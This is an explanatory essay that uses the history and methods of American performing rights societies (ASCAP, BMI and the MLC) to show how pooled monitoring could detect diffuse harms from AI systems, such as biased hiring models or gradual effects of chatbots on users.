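# Collective monitoring of diffuse AI harms: what performing rights societies show

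## Harms too thinly spread for any one person to detect

A diffuse harm is spread over many people, each of whom loses too little, or sees too little, to detect it or act on it alone. American songwriters suffered one in 1913. A songwriter with a popular tune could assume that orchestras were playing it every night in hundreds of restaurants she would never visit, and that none of them was paying her. Congress had given the owners of musical copyrights a right over public performance in 1897, and the Copyright Act of 1909 kept it for performances "for profit". But the right "is not self-enforcing", as the U.S. Supreme Court later put it in *BMI v. CBS* (1979). The songwriter had no practical way to learn which restaurants used her song, and the fee from one restaurant would not have covered the cost of finding out.

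Songwriters dealt with this problem by forming performing rights societies. Such a society licenses public performances of music for many songwriters and publishers, looks for unlicensed performances, and divides the fees among its members. The statutory definition, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Subject Matter and Scope of Copyright*, covers only "nondramatic musical works", such as songs, but not operas. Lawyers use the wider term "collecting society" for any body that manages copyright for many owners.

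People who use AI systems can be in a similar position. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes a user who reads her own conversations with an assistant one exchange at a time. She is unlikely to notice that they have drifted over several months, but the developer, which holds the data on all its users, could easily see it.

### Three kinds of diffuse harm

Some losses are too small to be worth pursuing. If a shop's pricing algorithm overcharged every customer by a dollar, a customer might well notice and still do nothing. Smuha (2021) calls this the threshold problem in *Beyond the individual*, a legal study of AI's harms.

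Other harms are visible only by comparison with other people. A woman rejected by a biased hiring model sees only her own rejection, and employers often reject qualified people, so she can't tell whether bias was the reason. Smuha calls this the knowledge gap problem and attributes it to the opacity of AI systems and the firms that use them. Even a person who suspects the harm will struggle to prove what caused it.

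Some harms to society have no identifiable victim. If a campaign uses AI to profile and manipulate voters, the damage to the election also affects citizens it never targeted. Smuha reserves the term "societal harm" for this case, where the harmed interest belongs to society at large and the harm exceeds the sum of individual losses. Such harm tends to appear late, after a practice has been repeated many times, and often results from the combined acts of several organisations.

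Songwriters went uncompensated mostly because each loss was too small to pursue, and partly because they did not know about it. Infringement was easier to recognise than most AI harms, since anyone who knew the song could identify it on hearing it, but someone had to be present when it was played. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) contrasts a dangerous chatbot answer, which an investigator can copy and inspect, with a slow change in a user's confidence or reliance on the assistant, which may leave nothing so clear to examine. If a user grows more isolated, the assistant may have contributed, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. Some harms are also too private for people to report, a limit that *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) illustrates with conversational AI and self-harm.

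Rules that apply to one incident at a time will miss much of this harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. Its example is OpenAI's 2025 figure of roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. None of those conversations would have crossed a reporting threshold on its own. The figure does not measure how many of those users ChatGPT made worse, which again requires a comparison. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

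### When pooling pays

For losses too small to pursue, the case for pooling is arithmetic. Let c be the yearly cost of checking one venue, and let L be what a given writer loses there in a year. A writer acting alone will check only if

L > c.

A group of n writers who share the cost should check if

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ > c.

Suppose that checking a restaurant costs $500 a year and that each of 1,000 writers loses $2 there. No writer would spend $500 to recover $2, but together they would recover $2,000 and keep $1,500 after costs, or $1.50 each. If the restaurant pays everything it owes, the scheme breaks even at 250 writers. With all 1,000 taking part, the group must collect at least a quarter of what the restaurant owes to cover the cost of the check.

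Besen and Kirby (1989), in *Compensating Creators of Intellectual Property*, a RAND study, state the same condition in words. When each use is worth little compared with the cost of enforcement, owners will collect only if they can cooperate to reduce that cost. Watt (2016), in *Collective Management as a Business Strategy for Creators*, adds that, besides the cost of checking, owners share the costs of finding the other party, agreeing a price and holding users to the contract. One organisation can do these things once for everybody, so its average cost falls as it grows, and Watt accepts that this makes it a natural monopoly. Besen and Kirby tentatively conclude that owners should use collective administration only for infringements they cannot handle individually.

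When a harm is visible only by comparison, pooling cases gives the group information that no member has alone. If a hiring model wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified men and 20 per cent of qualified women, one rejected woman learns almost nothing from her own rejection. The pooled results of 1,000 qualified applicants of each sex would show about 100 men and 200 women rejected, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap of much more than 30. The pool has to include successful applicants, because nobody can calculate a rejection rate without them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) makes the related point that many individual experiences of an AI system make sense only alongside other people's.

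Pooling private claims helps much less with societal harm, because the claims may add up to very little. Smuha looks to environmental law instead of copyright. The EU has a permanent agency that gathers and publishes information on the state of the environment, and members of the public can challenge some official decisions without showing personal loss. Songwriters' societies needed neither, because every unlicensed performance gave a copyright owner a claim.

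### Free-riding

Members of a group may not act even when the group would gain from it. In the example above, each writer's share of the $500 is 50 cents. If the inspector's work made the restaurant pay every writer, a writer who kept the 50 cents would still receive the $2. If enough writers keep their 50 cents for this reason, nobody hires the inspector.

The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this problem. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008) explains that someone who acts for the common good gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million. So small groups can often organise themselves, and large ones usually cannot. David Hume had noticed the pattern in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes his example of two neighbours who can easily agree to drain a meadow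 they share, while a thousand people would each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

Olson's remedy for large groups is the "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person has contributed. Performing rights societies have an unusually direct one, since they license only their members' works and pay only their members. They deduct their running costs from the fees before dividing the rest, so a writer who doesn't join saves almost no money and collects nothing.

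In October 1914, two well-known publishers outside the American performing rights society, Jos. W. Stern & Son and F. A. Mills, were offering restaurants their music for free. Members of the society told *Variety* that they did not object, because the outsiders would get no share once the restaurants gave in and paid (*60,000 Places Affected by "Cabaret Royalty"*, 1914).

The incentive works because the society has money it can withhold. It would be harder to copy where the remedy for a harm is a repair, because if complaints from a few hundred users led a developer to fix its model, every other user would benefit too.

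### The founding of ASCAP

Before 1912, publishers of American popular music earned their living from sheet music and paid performers to "plug" songs, so a restaurant that played a tune was helping its publisher. Then cabarets opened in New York, and their proprietors used songs from current Broadway shows without permission. Broadway's composers regarded this as theft, according to the Jazz Age Lawyer blog's *100 Years of Whacking the Music Melon* (2021). One of them, Louis Hirsch, had recently joined the New York branch of SACEM, the French performing rights society.

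On a rainy evening in October 1913, nine men met for dinner at Lüchow's, a German restaurant in Manhattan, where places had been set for 35. According to the blog post *Dinner at Lüchow's*, the lawyer Nathan Burkan brought a translation of SACEM's by-laws, and the group argued through them line by line. The problem, Burkan said, was that performances were "fleeting, ephemeral, and fugitive". The best-known man at the table was Victor Herbert, a composer of light opera. According to a story repeated in the Library of Congress's *ASCAP*, Herbert had taken up the cause after hearing a hotel musician play one of his pieces without payment.

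The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) was founded at the Hotel Claridge on 13 February 1914. Writers paid dues of $10 a year and publishers $50, according to EBSCO's *ASCAP Forms to Protect Writers and Publishers of Music*. Even an FBI agent who led an antitrust investigation of ASCAP in 1925 saw why they had joined. The Jazz Age Lawyer's *The Gospel of Performing Rights* quotes the agent's report that members "individually had no means of enforcing" their rights.

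ASCAP decided to charge venue owners rather than musicians, and to exempt vaudeville theatres, which publishers depended on for publicity. Each venue would pay a flat fee for the whole catalogue, an arrangement called a blanket licence. Restaurants and hotels were to pay $5, $10 or $15 a month according to size, and Burkan expected that nobody would bother to fight over so little. A member estimated for Variety that 60,000 establishments would bring in $12 million a year. That was too high, since it implied $200 from each establishment and the top rate came to only $180 a year.

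Four leading New York restaurants signed with ASCAP immediately: the Knickerbocker, Rector's, Churchill's and Faust's. Variety reported their fee as $120 a year, though Rector's paid $180 according to EBSCO's later account. Another 84 hotels and restaurants in the city signed in the first year. Others switched to old melodies or to music from publishers outside ASCAP. Proprietors who had always used music for free, and whose bandleaders had sometimes taken money to play it, denounced the "Music Tax" and went to court.

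Hotels and restaurants argued that a performance was not "for profit" if nobody bought a ticket to it. Two lawsuits tested this argument. The John Church Company, a publisher that did not belong to ASCAP, sued over a march that an orchestra played to diners at the Vanderbilt Hotel. It won an injunction, but the Second Circuit reversed the decision in *John Church Co. v. Hilliard Hotel Co.* (1915). Herbert and his co-owners sued Shanley's, a Broadway restaurant where professionals sang the title song of his comic opera *Sweethearts* from a stage. Herbert lost twice in the lower courts, which followed the hotel ruling.

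The Supreme Court heard the two cases together and reversed both in *Herbert v. Shanley Co.* (1917). Shanley's lawyers had argued that a guest who bought a meal could not insist on music, that meals cost the same with or without it, and that the song might have driven away more diners than it attracted. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that the public paid for the music as part of the whole evening. "If music did not pay it would be given up," he wrote, and in any case a purpose of profit was enough. This made songwriters' cases much easier to prove, because they had to show only that the restaurant had used a song in the course of business, not that the song had earned it anything. Courts later applied the ruling to cinemas and, as *Performing for profit* (Rosen, 2014) stresses, to radio.

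The ruling also allowed free-riding, since publishers outside ASCAP could rely on it without having helped pay for the case. Litigation had consumed most of ASCAP's early revenue, and it paid its first royalties only in April 1921. It divided $12,000 among 163 songwriters, about $74 each, and paid another $12,000 to the publishers.

### The jobs of a collective monitor

Watt divides the work of a collecting society into licensing, distribution, and monitoring with enforcement. For a comparison with AI, it helps to divide it instead into detecting, inferring, enforcing, funding and governing.

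Detection means getting evidence of particular events, which in 1914 required someone to listen. Inference means working out from incomplete evidence how large the harm is, who caused it and who bore it. ASCAP could not make such inferences at first. It required early licensees to send in complete logs of what they played, but the logs piled up unread. The composer Raymond Hubbell asked how many clerks it would take to process programmes from the entire United States, and how much would then be left for royalties. So in 1921 a committee of ten songwriters used their judgement to sort their colleagues into four classes, considering seniority and prestige as well as popularity. Tin Pan Alley veterans past their peak received $166.82 each, while Ira Gershwin received $7.36.

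Enforcing means making the responsible party pay or stop, and after 1917 ASCAP had the legal power to do that. Funding has to cover the years before any money comes in, which took seven years for ASCAP. Governing means settling who belongs, who decides, and who can overrule them. By the 1930s ASCAP was shutting out whole genres, including blues, country and gospel. Little limited the prices it could charge until 1941, when the US government bound it with a consent decree, a court order that both sides had agreed to.

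## How performing rights societies find out what is played

A performing rights society has to detect unlicensed performances and divide the fees from licensed ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Support of the Joint Motion* (2000), which argued for revising ASCAP's consent decree, lists these as separate jobs. The two jobs need very different amounts of evidence. One song played on one evening can prove that a bar infringed copyright, but to divide the bar's fee correctly, the society would have to know everything the bar played all year.

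The blanket licence makes it harder for societies to learn what is played. A bar pays the same whatever it plays, so it has no reason to keep a record. Small businesses like the licence for this reason, according to BMI's *Comments of Broadcast Music, Inc* (2025). BMI, ASCAP's main American rival, admits that the licence's simplicity leaves it without data on what bars and restaurants play.

BMI wrote those comments for the U.S. Copyright Office, which had opened an inquiry after members of Congress passed on complaints from businesses. ASCAP also replied. Both societies argued against new regulation, so their accounts of how they collect data are more reliable than their assurances that the results are fair.

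### Investigators

The oldest method is to send somebody to listen. *What to Do When the Copyright Policeman Knocks on Your Door* (Lalone, 2004) describes how this works. A local investigator notes each song, the performer and the time, and ASCAP compares the list with its repertoire, all the works it is entitled to license. Lalone, a Michigan lawyer, had seen these logs used against clients and thought them well organised. Societies also base their lawsuits on them.

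The main cost of visiting a venue is a person's time, and each venue's licence fee is small. A BMI licence for a bar often costs just over a dollar a day, or roughly $400 a year. If a visit cost $100, four visits would use up the year's fee. A society can afford one visit that persuades a bar to take out a licence, because the bar may keep paying for years, but not weekly visits to hear what the band is playing.

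Investigators miss music played when they are not there, and they cannot always tell by listening whether a venue needs a licence. American law lets many small businesses play radio and television broadcasts without one, including restaurants and bars under 3,750 square feet and shops under 2,000. Larger premises can qualify if they limit their speakers and screens. To apply these rules exactly, a society would have to measure the floor and count the equipment. ASCAP says in its *Comments of the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (2025) that it cannot afford to inspect every venue, so it generally treats those that probably qualify as exempt. BMI cites studies from around 1998, when Congress widened the exemption, which estimated that about 70 per cent of restaurants and bars qualified.

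### Logs, cue sheets and set lists

ASCAP used to employ people to listen to the radio and write down the songs. A good listener can recognise a tune in any version, but can follow only one station at a time.

Television producers do much of the monitoring themselves by preparing a cue sheet for each programme, which lists its music minute by minute. ASCAP buys broadcast schedules, works out which programmes each channel showed, and looks up the cue sheets. This is expensive, but television brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Cue sheets for films and drama series tend to be fairly complete, because the producers had to get permission to include the music. Those for live sport are less complete, since nobody normally logs the songs played in the stadium, and local news has similar gaps. ASCAP staff check some cue sheets against the programmes.

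The equivalent record for concerts is the set list. ASCAP asks managers, promoters and venues for set lists, but more often than not they do not provide them. Its staff then look for the songs concert by concert, using sources such as setlist.fm, a website that publishes reported set lists. Because this takes a lot of work, ASCAP concentrates on the highest-earning tours and festivals and on larger or better-known venues. If a band opens for a major act on one of those tours, ASCAP also looks for set lists from the band's own small shows. BMI asks for set lists from the headliners and opening acts at the 300 highest-earning tours and festivals each quarter.

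A musician who plays only in small clubs has to report her own shows. ASCAP members do this on the OnStage website, and BMI members use BMI Live, which accepts reports covering up to six months of performances. ASCAP pays all its writers and publishers whose works appear on a submitted list, including those who were not on stage. But a songwriter whose work other people perform depends on them to file the report, because otherwise the society has no way to tell that the show took place.

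Self-reporting costs the society little, but it gives performers a reason to exaggerate because each claim brings in money. Low payments reduce this incentive somewhat, though they also give honest performers less reason to fill in the form. ASCAP bases the payment on the venue's licence fee and warns that one show at a club paying a few dollars a day will earn very little.

### The arithmetic of sampling

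A census records every use of a song, while a sample records some uses and estimates the rest. ASCAP takes a census for a given type of licensee when collecting and processing the data would cost a small enough share of the income from that type. Otherwise it prefers a sample, spread over every region, time of day, day of the year, and type and size of licensee. Independent experts design and monitor these surveys. The consent decree requires ASCAP to base its payments mainly on an objective survey or census of performances.

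Even a well-designed sample treats minor songwriters much less reliably than famous ones. Suppose a society samples a fraction f of all airtime, and each play of a song has the same chance f of falling in the sample, independently of the others. The sample misses any one play with probability 1 − f. It therefore misses a song with k plays entirely with probability

(1 − f)^k.

If the sample catches X plays, the society estimates the total as X/f. With a 1 per cent sample, this means multiplying by 100. X follows a binomial distribution with mean fk and variance fk(1 − f), so the average of X/f over many samples is k, the true number of plays. In other words, the estimate is unbiased. Its standard deviation is √(k(1 − f)/f), and dividing that by k gives the relative error:

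√((1 − f)/(fk)).

For a 1 per cent sample, the formulas give these results:

| True number of plays | Chance of missing the song entirely | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 60% | about 141% |
| 500 | about 0.7% | about 44% |
| 5,000 | practically zero | about 14% |

About 60 per cent of the time, the sample misses the song with 50 plays and the society credits it with none. About 31 per cent of the time, the sample catches one play and the society credits the song with 100. The other 9 per cent of the time, the society credits it with 200 or more. If each play is worth a dollar, the songwriter should receive $50 but receives nothing, $100, or at least $200. These payments average $50, but in any one year the songwriter probably receives nothing. The error is proportionally smaller for the song with 5,000 plays, which the society will usually credit with between 4,300 and 5,700.

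Sampling more airtime improves the estimate only slowly. To estimate the 50-play song as accurately as a 1 per cent sample estimates the 5,000-play song, the society would have to sample about half of all airtime. The songwriter could instead wait for her plays to add up. If her song had 50 plays every quarter, it would have 5,000 after 25 years, and the society's running estimate of that total would be out by only about 14 per cent.

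The same arithmetic applies to groups of songs. A hundred songs with 50 plays each have 5,000 plays in total, which the society can estimate quite well in a single quarter. It can therefore know roughly how much money minor songwriters should receive as a group but still divide that money among them very inaccurately.

The formulas understate the error if plays cluster. Suppose a survey records whole days of particular stations, and one local station accounts for most of a song's 50 plays. The sample will then tend to include several plays or none, and the error will be larger than 141 per cent.

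### Audio fingerprinting

Audio fingerprinting lets computers do most of the monitoring of radio. The method behind the phone app Shazam is a well-known example and works in four steps.

1. Software turns a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment. It keeps only the peaks, the points that are louder than everything around them, because these are the most likely to survive compression and background noise.
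2. The software pairs each peak with a few others that come shortly after it. For each pair, it combines the two frequencies and the time between them into a short code. It stores the code in a database, along with the name of the recording and the time at which the pair occurs.
3. The software then makes codes from a few seconds of a broadcast in the same way and looks them up in the database. A single code may appear in thousands of recordings, so one match means little.
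4. For each candidate recording, the software compares the times of the matching codes. Suppose codes from 2, 3 and 5.5 seconds into the broadcast clip occur at 62, 63 and 65.5 seconds in a stored recording. The difference is 60 seconds every time, which suggests that the clip starts one minute into that recording. Matches that occur by chance would give scattered differences.

Once the database exists, checking another hour of radio costs little. Specialist companies can monitor thousands of stations at once and sell the results to the societies. ASCAP describes the cost as significant but well worth paying, since it collects many tens of millions of dollars a year from commercial radio. BMI has continuous data from a large percentage of its licensed commercial stations and treats it as a census. For those stations, the sampling error that hurt minor songwriters has mostly disappeared.

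However, a fingerprint identifies a recording, while performing rights societies pay for songs, so they still have to look up which song the recording contains and who owns it. When a band plays the song live, the timing is slightly different and the key often is too, so the codes will not match those of the record. The method also misses any recording that is not in the database.

These limits matter most in bars. ASCAP has looked at companies that offer to monitor physical venues, but worries that crowd noise would spoil the matches. Plugging the equipment into the soundboard would remove the noise, but live performances would still differ from the recordings. ASCAP would also have to recruit a representative sample of the tens of thousands of venues that host live music, and make sure that nobody switched the equipment off. It doubts that bars' fees could justify the expense. Both societies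 argue that if regulators want better data from bars, the bars should bear the burden of providing it.

### Using radio as a proxy for bars

The societies decided that even sampling what bars play would cost too much, so they divide most of the money from bars according to what people play elsewhere. ASCAP does the same with fees from shops, gyms, museums and roller rinks. BMI uses its data from radio, streaming, concerts and other sources as the proxy. This method underpays songwriters whose work people hear mainly in bars. Members of Congress asked the Copyright Office to examine how the societies' practices affect lesser-known artists.

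A proxy causes a different kind of error from a sample. Suppose jazz makes up 20 per cent of the music in bars and 2 per cent of the music on radio. If bars pay $1 million in fees, jazz writers should receive $200,000, but dividing the fees by radio's mix of music would give them only $20,000. Monitoring every second of radio would remove all the sampling error and still leave the jazz writers $180,000 short. The errors would not cancel over time either, because the proxy would underpay the same people every year.

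Nobody can tell how large the bias is without knowing what bars play. BMI argues that streaming has made its proxy more accurate, because it now has data on a much wider range of songwriters. That is plausible for a bar that plays popular playlists, but less so for one that books local bands. BMI cannot test the claim against bars' own records, because bars do not have to keep any. A one-off study that sent human listeners to a few hundred bars could measure the bias without the cost of permanent monitoring.

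The societies have some defence, because fees from these venues make up a very small part of their income, so even a large percentage error moves little money. OnStage and BMI Live also let performers claim royalties for particular shows. But if a society spends money on monitoring only where it earns money, it will know least about the places where unknown songwriters tend to start.

### Reports from streaming services

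Streaming services automatically record each stream and send the societies files listing the recordings played. BMI processes data on more than two trillion performances a year, much of it from services such as Spotify and YouTube. Reporting works so well partly because other parts of copyright law already require digital services to record and report their use of music. The services have built systems to do that, so they can send similar data to ASCAP and BMI at little extra cost.

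In 2000, the U.S. Department of Justice expected cheaper tracking to weaken the case for collective licensing. If a computer could identify and report every song played, owners and users might be able to deal with each other directly. Tracking did become cheap, but the number of songs and owners grew enormously, and someone still had to match each stream to the song's owners. In 2018, Congress created a new collective licence for streaming.

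The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) administers that licence. It handles "mechanical" rights, which cover the copying of a song, so it is a collecting society but not a performing rights society. Streaming services that use its blanket licence must report their plays every month and pay the royalties due. They also pay a separate fee that, according to the U.S. Copyright Office (2026), covers the MLC's reasonable running costs. Songwriters and publishers pay nothing to belong.

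This arrangement solves the funding problem that nearly caused ASCAP to fail in its early years. The MLC's *Annual Report 2025* puts its spending for the year at $43.9 million, most of it covered by the services' fee for 2025. That was less than 5 per cent of the $943.5 million in royalties it processed for the year's streams. ASCAP keeps about 10 per cent of what it collects, but it deals with hundreds of thousands of customers, while the MLC dealt with 67 services as of March 2026. The services have now put a quarter of a billion dollars into setting up and running the MLC, according to their trade association, DIMA, in *U.S. Copyright Office's Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026).

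The MLC takes some steps to enforce the duty to report. In 2025 it sent formal default notices to 13 services, three of which had failed to provide monthly reports. Eleven services corrected their defaults, and the MLC terminated the licences of the other two, Napster and Music Health.

Disputes and fraud can occur even when reports are complete. In 2024, the MLC sued Spotify for reclassifying its Premium subscriptions as "bundles" after it added audiobooks. The dispute is over how to price the streams, not how many there were, and the case was still going in June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation* (2026). Reports may also include streams that no one listened to. BMI cites a 2020 court filing in which Spotify accused a record label's founder of generating artificial streams to collect royalties. The parties later settled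 and withdrew their claims. The MLC checks its data for suspicious patterns and uses an outside company, Beatdapp, to help detect fraud.

### Matching songs to their owners

A streaming service reports recordings, and the MLC has to match each one to a song in its database, then find everyone who owns a share of that song. At the end of 2025, the MLC had over 74,000 members and its database held more than 52.6 million works. By June 2026, it had nearly 90,000 members and data on more than 54 million songs, and had distributed almost $4 billion in total (The MLC, 2026, press release).

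For streams in 2025, the MLC initially matched 84.5 per cent of royalties to a song. It keeps trying to match the rest as members register songs and suggest matches, and by March 2026 the rate had risen to 88.6 per cent. For all streams from 2021 to 2025, the rate was 91.9 per cent. The improvement can take years. The rate for 2021 started at 83.1 per cent and has reached 93.9 per cent.

These rates measure money, so they overstate how well the system works for minor songwriters. If one hit earned $92,000 and 800 obscure songs earned $10 each, a collective that matched only the hit would have a match rate of 92 per cent, despite failing to identify 800 of the 801 songs. The MLC's record is much better than that, but the number of unmatched recordings is large. By the end of 2025, it had shared data on more than 6.6 million of them with independent music distributors, hoping that the distributors'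 customers would recognise their work.

Matching a song does not guarantee that anyone receives the money. In March 2026, the MLC still held $477.2 million in royalties for streams from 2021 to 2024, almost 14 per cent of the total for those years. Of the money held, $253.3 million was unmatched, meaning that the MLC had not linked the recording to a song. Another $203.8 million was unclaimed, meaning that the MLC knew the song but nobody had claimed some or all of the shares in it. The remaining $20.1 million was on hold for other reasons.

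Searching for the owners can get them paid. In 2025, the MLC found and enrolled more than 220 people and companies who were owed royalties, and paid them nearly $4 million, or around $18,000 each. Older records are harder to repair. Streaming services gave the MLC about $397 million in royalties from 2007 to 2020 that they had been unable to match. By June 2026, the MLC had distributed just under 60 per cent of it.

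That month, the Copyright Office renewed the MLC's designation after its first periodic review. The review drew more than 60 comments, most of them strongly supportive. Music Business Worldwide reported that the Office called the licence a great success but recommended that the MLC improve its database tools, its disclosure of match rates and the transparency of its investments. The next review should begin in January 2029.

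The law requires the MLC to eventually distribute any remaining unmatched and unclaimed money according to market share, so a publisher with a tenth of the market would get roughly a tenth of it. The MLC plans to start in 2027. Houghton (2026), in *ARTISTS*, reports that it will distribute $424 million in April, and warns songwriters who have not registered that their money will go to major publishers and artists. Like the use of radio for bars, this pays the people the system can identify instead of those it can't.

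## How performing rights societies make users pay

A performing rights society can offer a bar owner a licence, and if she refuses and keeps playing its members' songs, it can sue her for copyright infringement. It cannot fine the bar or close it.

### From first letter to judgment

The societies do much of their searching from a desk. Their employees read social media posts, venue websites and event calendars, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts. In 2009, Hotel Online reported that about five people covered Virginia and North Carolina for ASCAP, looking for leads online and noting which businesses had opened or closed.

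The society then sends the owner a letter and brochures. If she does not reply, its staff phone her, and eventually someone visits. The Daily Record (2008) described a BMI phone bank of 125 people in Nashville, with a "Call of the Month" award for staff who explained the rules well to hostile owners.

The Blue Moon, a bar in Richmond, Kentucky, went through all these stages, according to the judgment of the U.S. District Court (2019). Its BMI licence expired at the end of 2005. By September 2014, BMI had learned that the bar was putting on live music without a licence. Over the next two and a half years, BMI repeatedly wrote and phoned to offer a new one. In April 2015, it told the owner and her son, who helped manage the bar, to stop performing its music, but they carried on.

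In April 2017, BMI sent an investigator to the bar, who recorded a performance and listed three songs from BMI's repertoire. A BMI employee checked the report and found a fourth. BMI and the publishers sued over those four songs. They had to prove that the songs were original, that the copyrights were valid, that the plaintiffs owned them, that the bar had performed the songs in public, and that it had no permission. Registration certificates were enough to prove the first three points unless the bar could rebut them. The investigator's report was their evidence of the performance. BMI's evidence also showed that the bar had no licence, and the owner and her son admitted that BMI had repeatedly offered them one.

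Their main defence was a legal exemption for performances with no commercial purpose. The bar charged no entry fee, the band played unpaid for its own enjoyment, and the business only broke even. Citing *Herbert v. Shanley* among other cases, the judge replied that a bar is a for-profit business even if it never makes a profit. The judge decided the case without a trial because the defendants had no evidence to dispute the infringement. The court awarded $14,000 in damages plus legal fees, and banned the bar from performing anything in BMI's repertoire until it bought a licence.

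Some owners don't respond even when a society sues them. BMI sent 16 letters to a bar called Rivarly's and phoned it 28 times, then sued and asked for a default judgment. Willamette Law Online's *Broad. Music, Inc. v. Northside Rivarly's LLC* (2013) lists a copyright registration and an investigator's affidavit as the evidence such a case requires.

### Damages without proof of loss

If songwriters could recover only what they had lost, these lawsuits would not be worth the cost of an investigator and a lawyer. BMI estimated the Blue Moon's unpaid fees at $5,108.40 for September 2014 to January 2019, or a little over $3 a day. Those fees would have covered BMI's entire repertoire, so the loss from four songs on one evening was probably less than $3.

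Under the U.S. Code's *§ 504. Remedies for infringement* (2024), copyright owners can claim statutory damages, which a court awards within limits set by law, without proving a loss. The legal guide *Statutory Damages* gives the range as $750 to $30,000 per work infringed. A court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringer acted wilfully, and as little as $200 if the infringer proves that the infringement was innocent. The owner gets one award per work, however many times a bar played it, so a society doesn't need to count performances before it sues.

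A performing rights society does not have to prove that a venue owner intended to infringe. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Meadowlake Ltd* (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center), a restaurant owner argued that the music was performed by the bands and the people who switched on the recordings, not by him. The Sixth Circuit held him liable because he had profited from the infringement and failed to stop it. His ignorance of what they played was no defence. If it had been, any owner could have escaped liability by letting the band choose the songs and never asking about them.

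Intent still affects how much a court awards, so the letters also serve as evidence. ASCAP tried more than 80 times to contact Frisky Frogs, a Nashville venue, about its unlicensed music. The court called the venue's conduct a "glaring example of willful infringement" and awarded $40,000 for four songs, according to the law firm Dorsey's *Music Public Performance Rights*.

For four songs, the normal range is $3,000 to $120,000, and the maximum for wilful infringement is $600,000. In cases against bars, judges tend to stay near the bottom of the range. They weigh how much the infringer was to blame, the money it saved or made, the owner's lost revenue and the need for deterrence, and some start from the unpaid licence fees. BMI told the Blue Moon court that awards of three to five times the fees were appropriate, but asked for $28,000, about five and a half times the fees. The judge awarded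 2.7 times the fees, after noting that the bar made no profit. In *Broadcast Music, Inc., et al v. Mickey Milligan's, Inc., et al* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina doubled the $6,354.85 that a billiards hall owed.

A more recent case shows the same gap between the claim and the award. BMI sued Ottobar, a Baltimore rock club, over three karaoke songs and asked for $60,000. The club admitted liability, and the judge awarded just over $12,000, according to Mealey's June report, *Baltimore Bar Owes $12K In Damages After Copyright Summary Judgment* (2026). He added $6,500 in legal fees, according to The Baltimore Banner.

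The figures can be much larger when the user is a media company. In June 2026, Global Music Rights (GMR), a small society that represents high-profile songwriters, sued the music service Music Choice over 95 songs after the service's licence lapsed. GMR asked for the maximum for each song, about $14.25 million in total. The two companies settled in August without disclosing the terms, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global Music Rights and Music Choice settle 95-song copyright case*.

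### The blanket licence as a detection device

Because a blanket licence covers the whole repertoire, the owner does not have to look up who wrote each song, and the band can take requests. That makes it easy to sell. BMI represents more than 22 million works and offers over 60 kinds of licence for different businesses and uses of music. (Whether selling songs in bulk restrains trade is a question for antitrust law.)

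The blanket licence also makes unlicensed use much easier to detect. To show that a venue needs a licence, the society only has to catch it playing some song from the repertoire. BMI and ASCAP together covered about 92 per cent of the musical works performed in the United States in 2023. Suppose that BMI's share is 45 per cent, that an investigator hears 20 songs, and that each is an independent draw from the national mix. The chance that none of them belongs to BMI is

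0.55²⁰,

or about 1 in 156,000. Now suppose that a songwriter working alone owns one song, which accounts for one in every 10,000 performances. An investigator who hears 20 songs has only a 0.2 per cent chance of hearing hers, and she would need about 500 such visits, on average, to catch it once.

Almost every bar plays music, so a society can write to a bar before checking that it does. Foster Garvey's *BMI Strikes Again, Brings Music Licensing Lawsuit Against Kirkland Restaurant* explains that BMI may know a restaurant plays music, or may simply have found it on Google. Writing first saves the cost of visiting venues that will pay after a letter. But the society will also write to some venues that owe nothing, such as those small enough to be exempt, and their owners then have to work out whether the demand is correct.

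### When it pays to buy a licence

An owner who cares only about money will buy a licence if it costs less than the expected penalty for going without. Let F be the fee, p the chance that the society sues and wins, and A the likely award. The owner should pay if

F < p × A.

BMI, for example, phoned Fosters American Grille, a restaurant in Raleigh, North Carolina, 56 times and sent it 29 letters before suing over four songs. In 2011 a federal court awarded $30,450 in statutory damages and $10,742.25 in attorney's fees, according to MTLR's *Here’s Some Food for Thought…* (2012), a law review's blog post. Techdirt's *Restaurant Owner Ordered To Pay BMI $30,450 For 'Illegally Playing' Four Unlicensed* reported that a licence would have cost $6,060 a year. Counting only the damages, the licence was cheaper if the chance of being sued was above about 20 per cent ($6,060 divided by $30,450).

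Adding the attorney's fees raises the cost of losing to $41,192 and lowers the break-even chance to about 15 per cent. Both calculations count only one year's fee, but Fosters had gone without a licence for more than two years, according to BMI's *News Report Explores Value of Music and Costs of Infringement* (2011). Two years of fees came to $12,120, so the break-even chance over that period was about 29 per cent. The restaurant's own legal bills would lower it again.

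The size of the venue may matter less than it seems. Suppose that a court always awards m times the unpaid fees. After T years the owner owes T × F, so she should have paid if

T × F < p × m × T × F,

which simplifies to p > 1/m. If courts double the fees, the break-even chance is 50 per cent for any venue, large or small. If they award three to five times the fees, it falls to between 33 and 20 per cent. Legal costs change this result, because they do not shrink in proportion to the fee. In one case that Courthouse News reported, a club had to pay $15,200 for four songs and then $17,285 for the other side's lawyers and costs.

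Most unlicensed venues face far less than a 20 per cent chance of a lawsuit. A Raleigh television station reporting on Fosters in 2011 counted 38 BMI suits across the country so far that year. At the time, BMI licensed more than 600,000 businesses. If there was one unlicensed business for every 20 licensed ones, about 30,000 were unlicensed, and BMI would have sued only about 1 in 800 of those.

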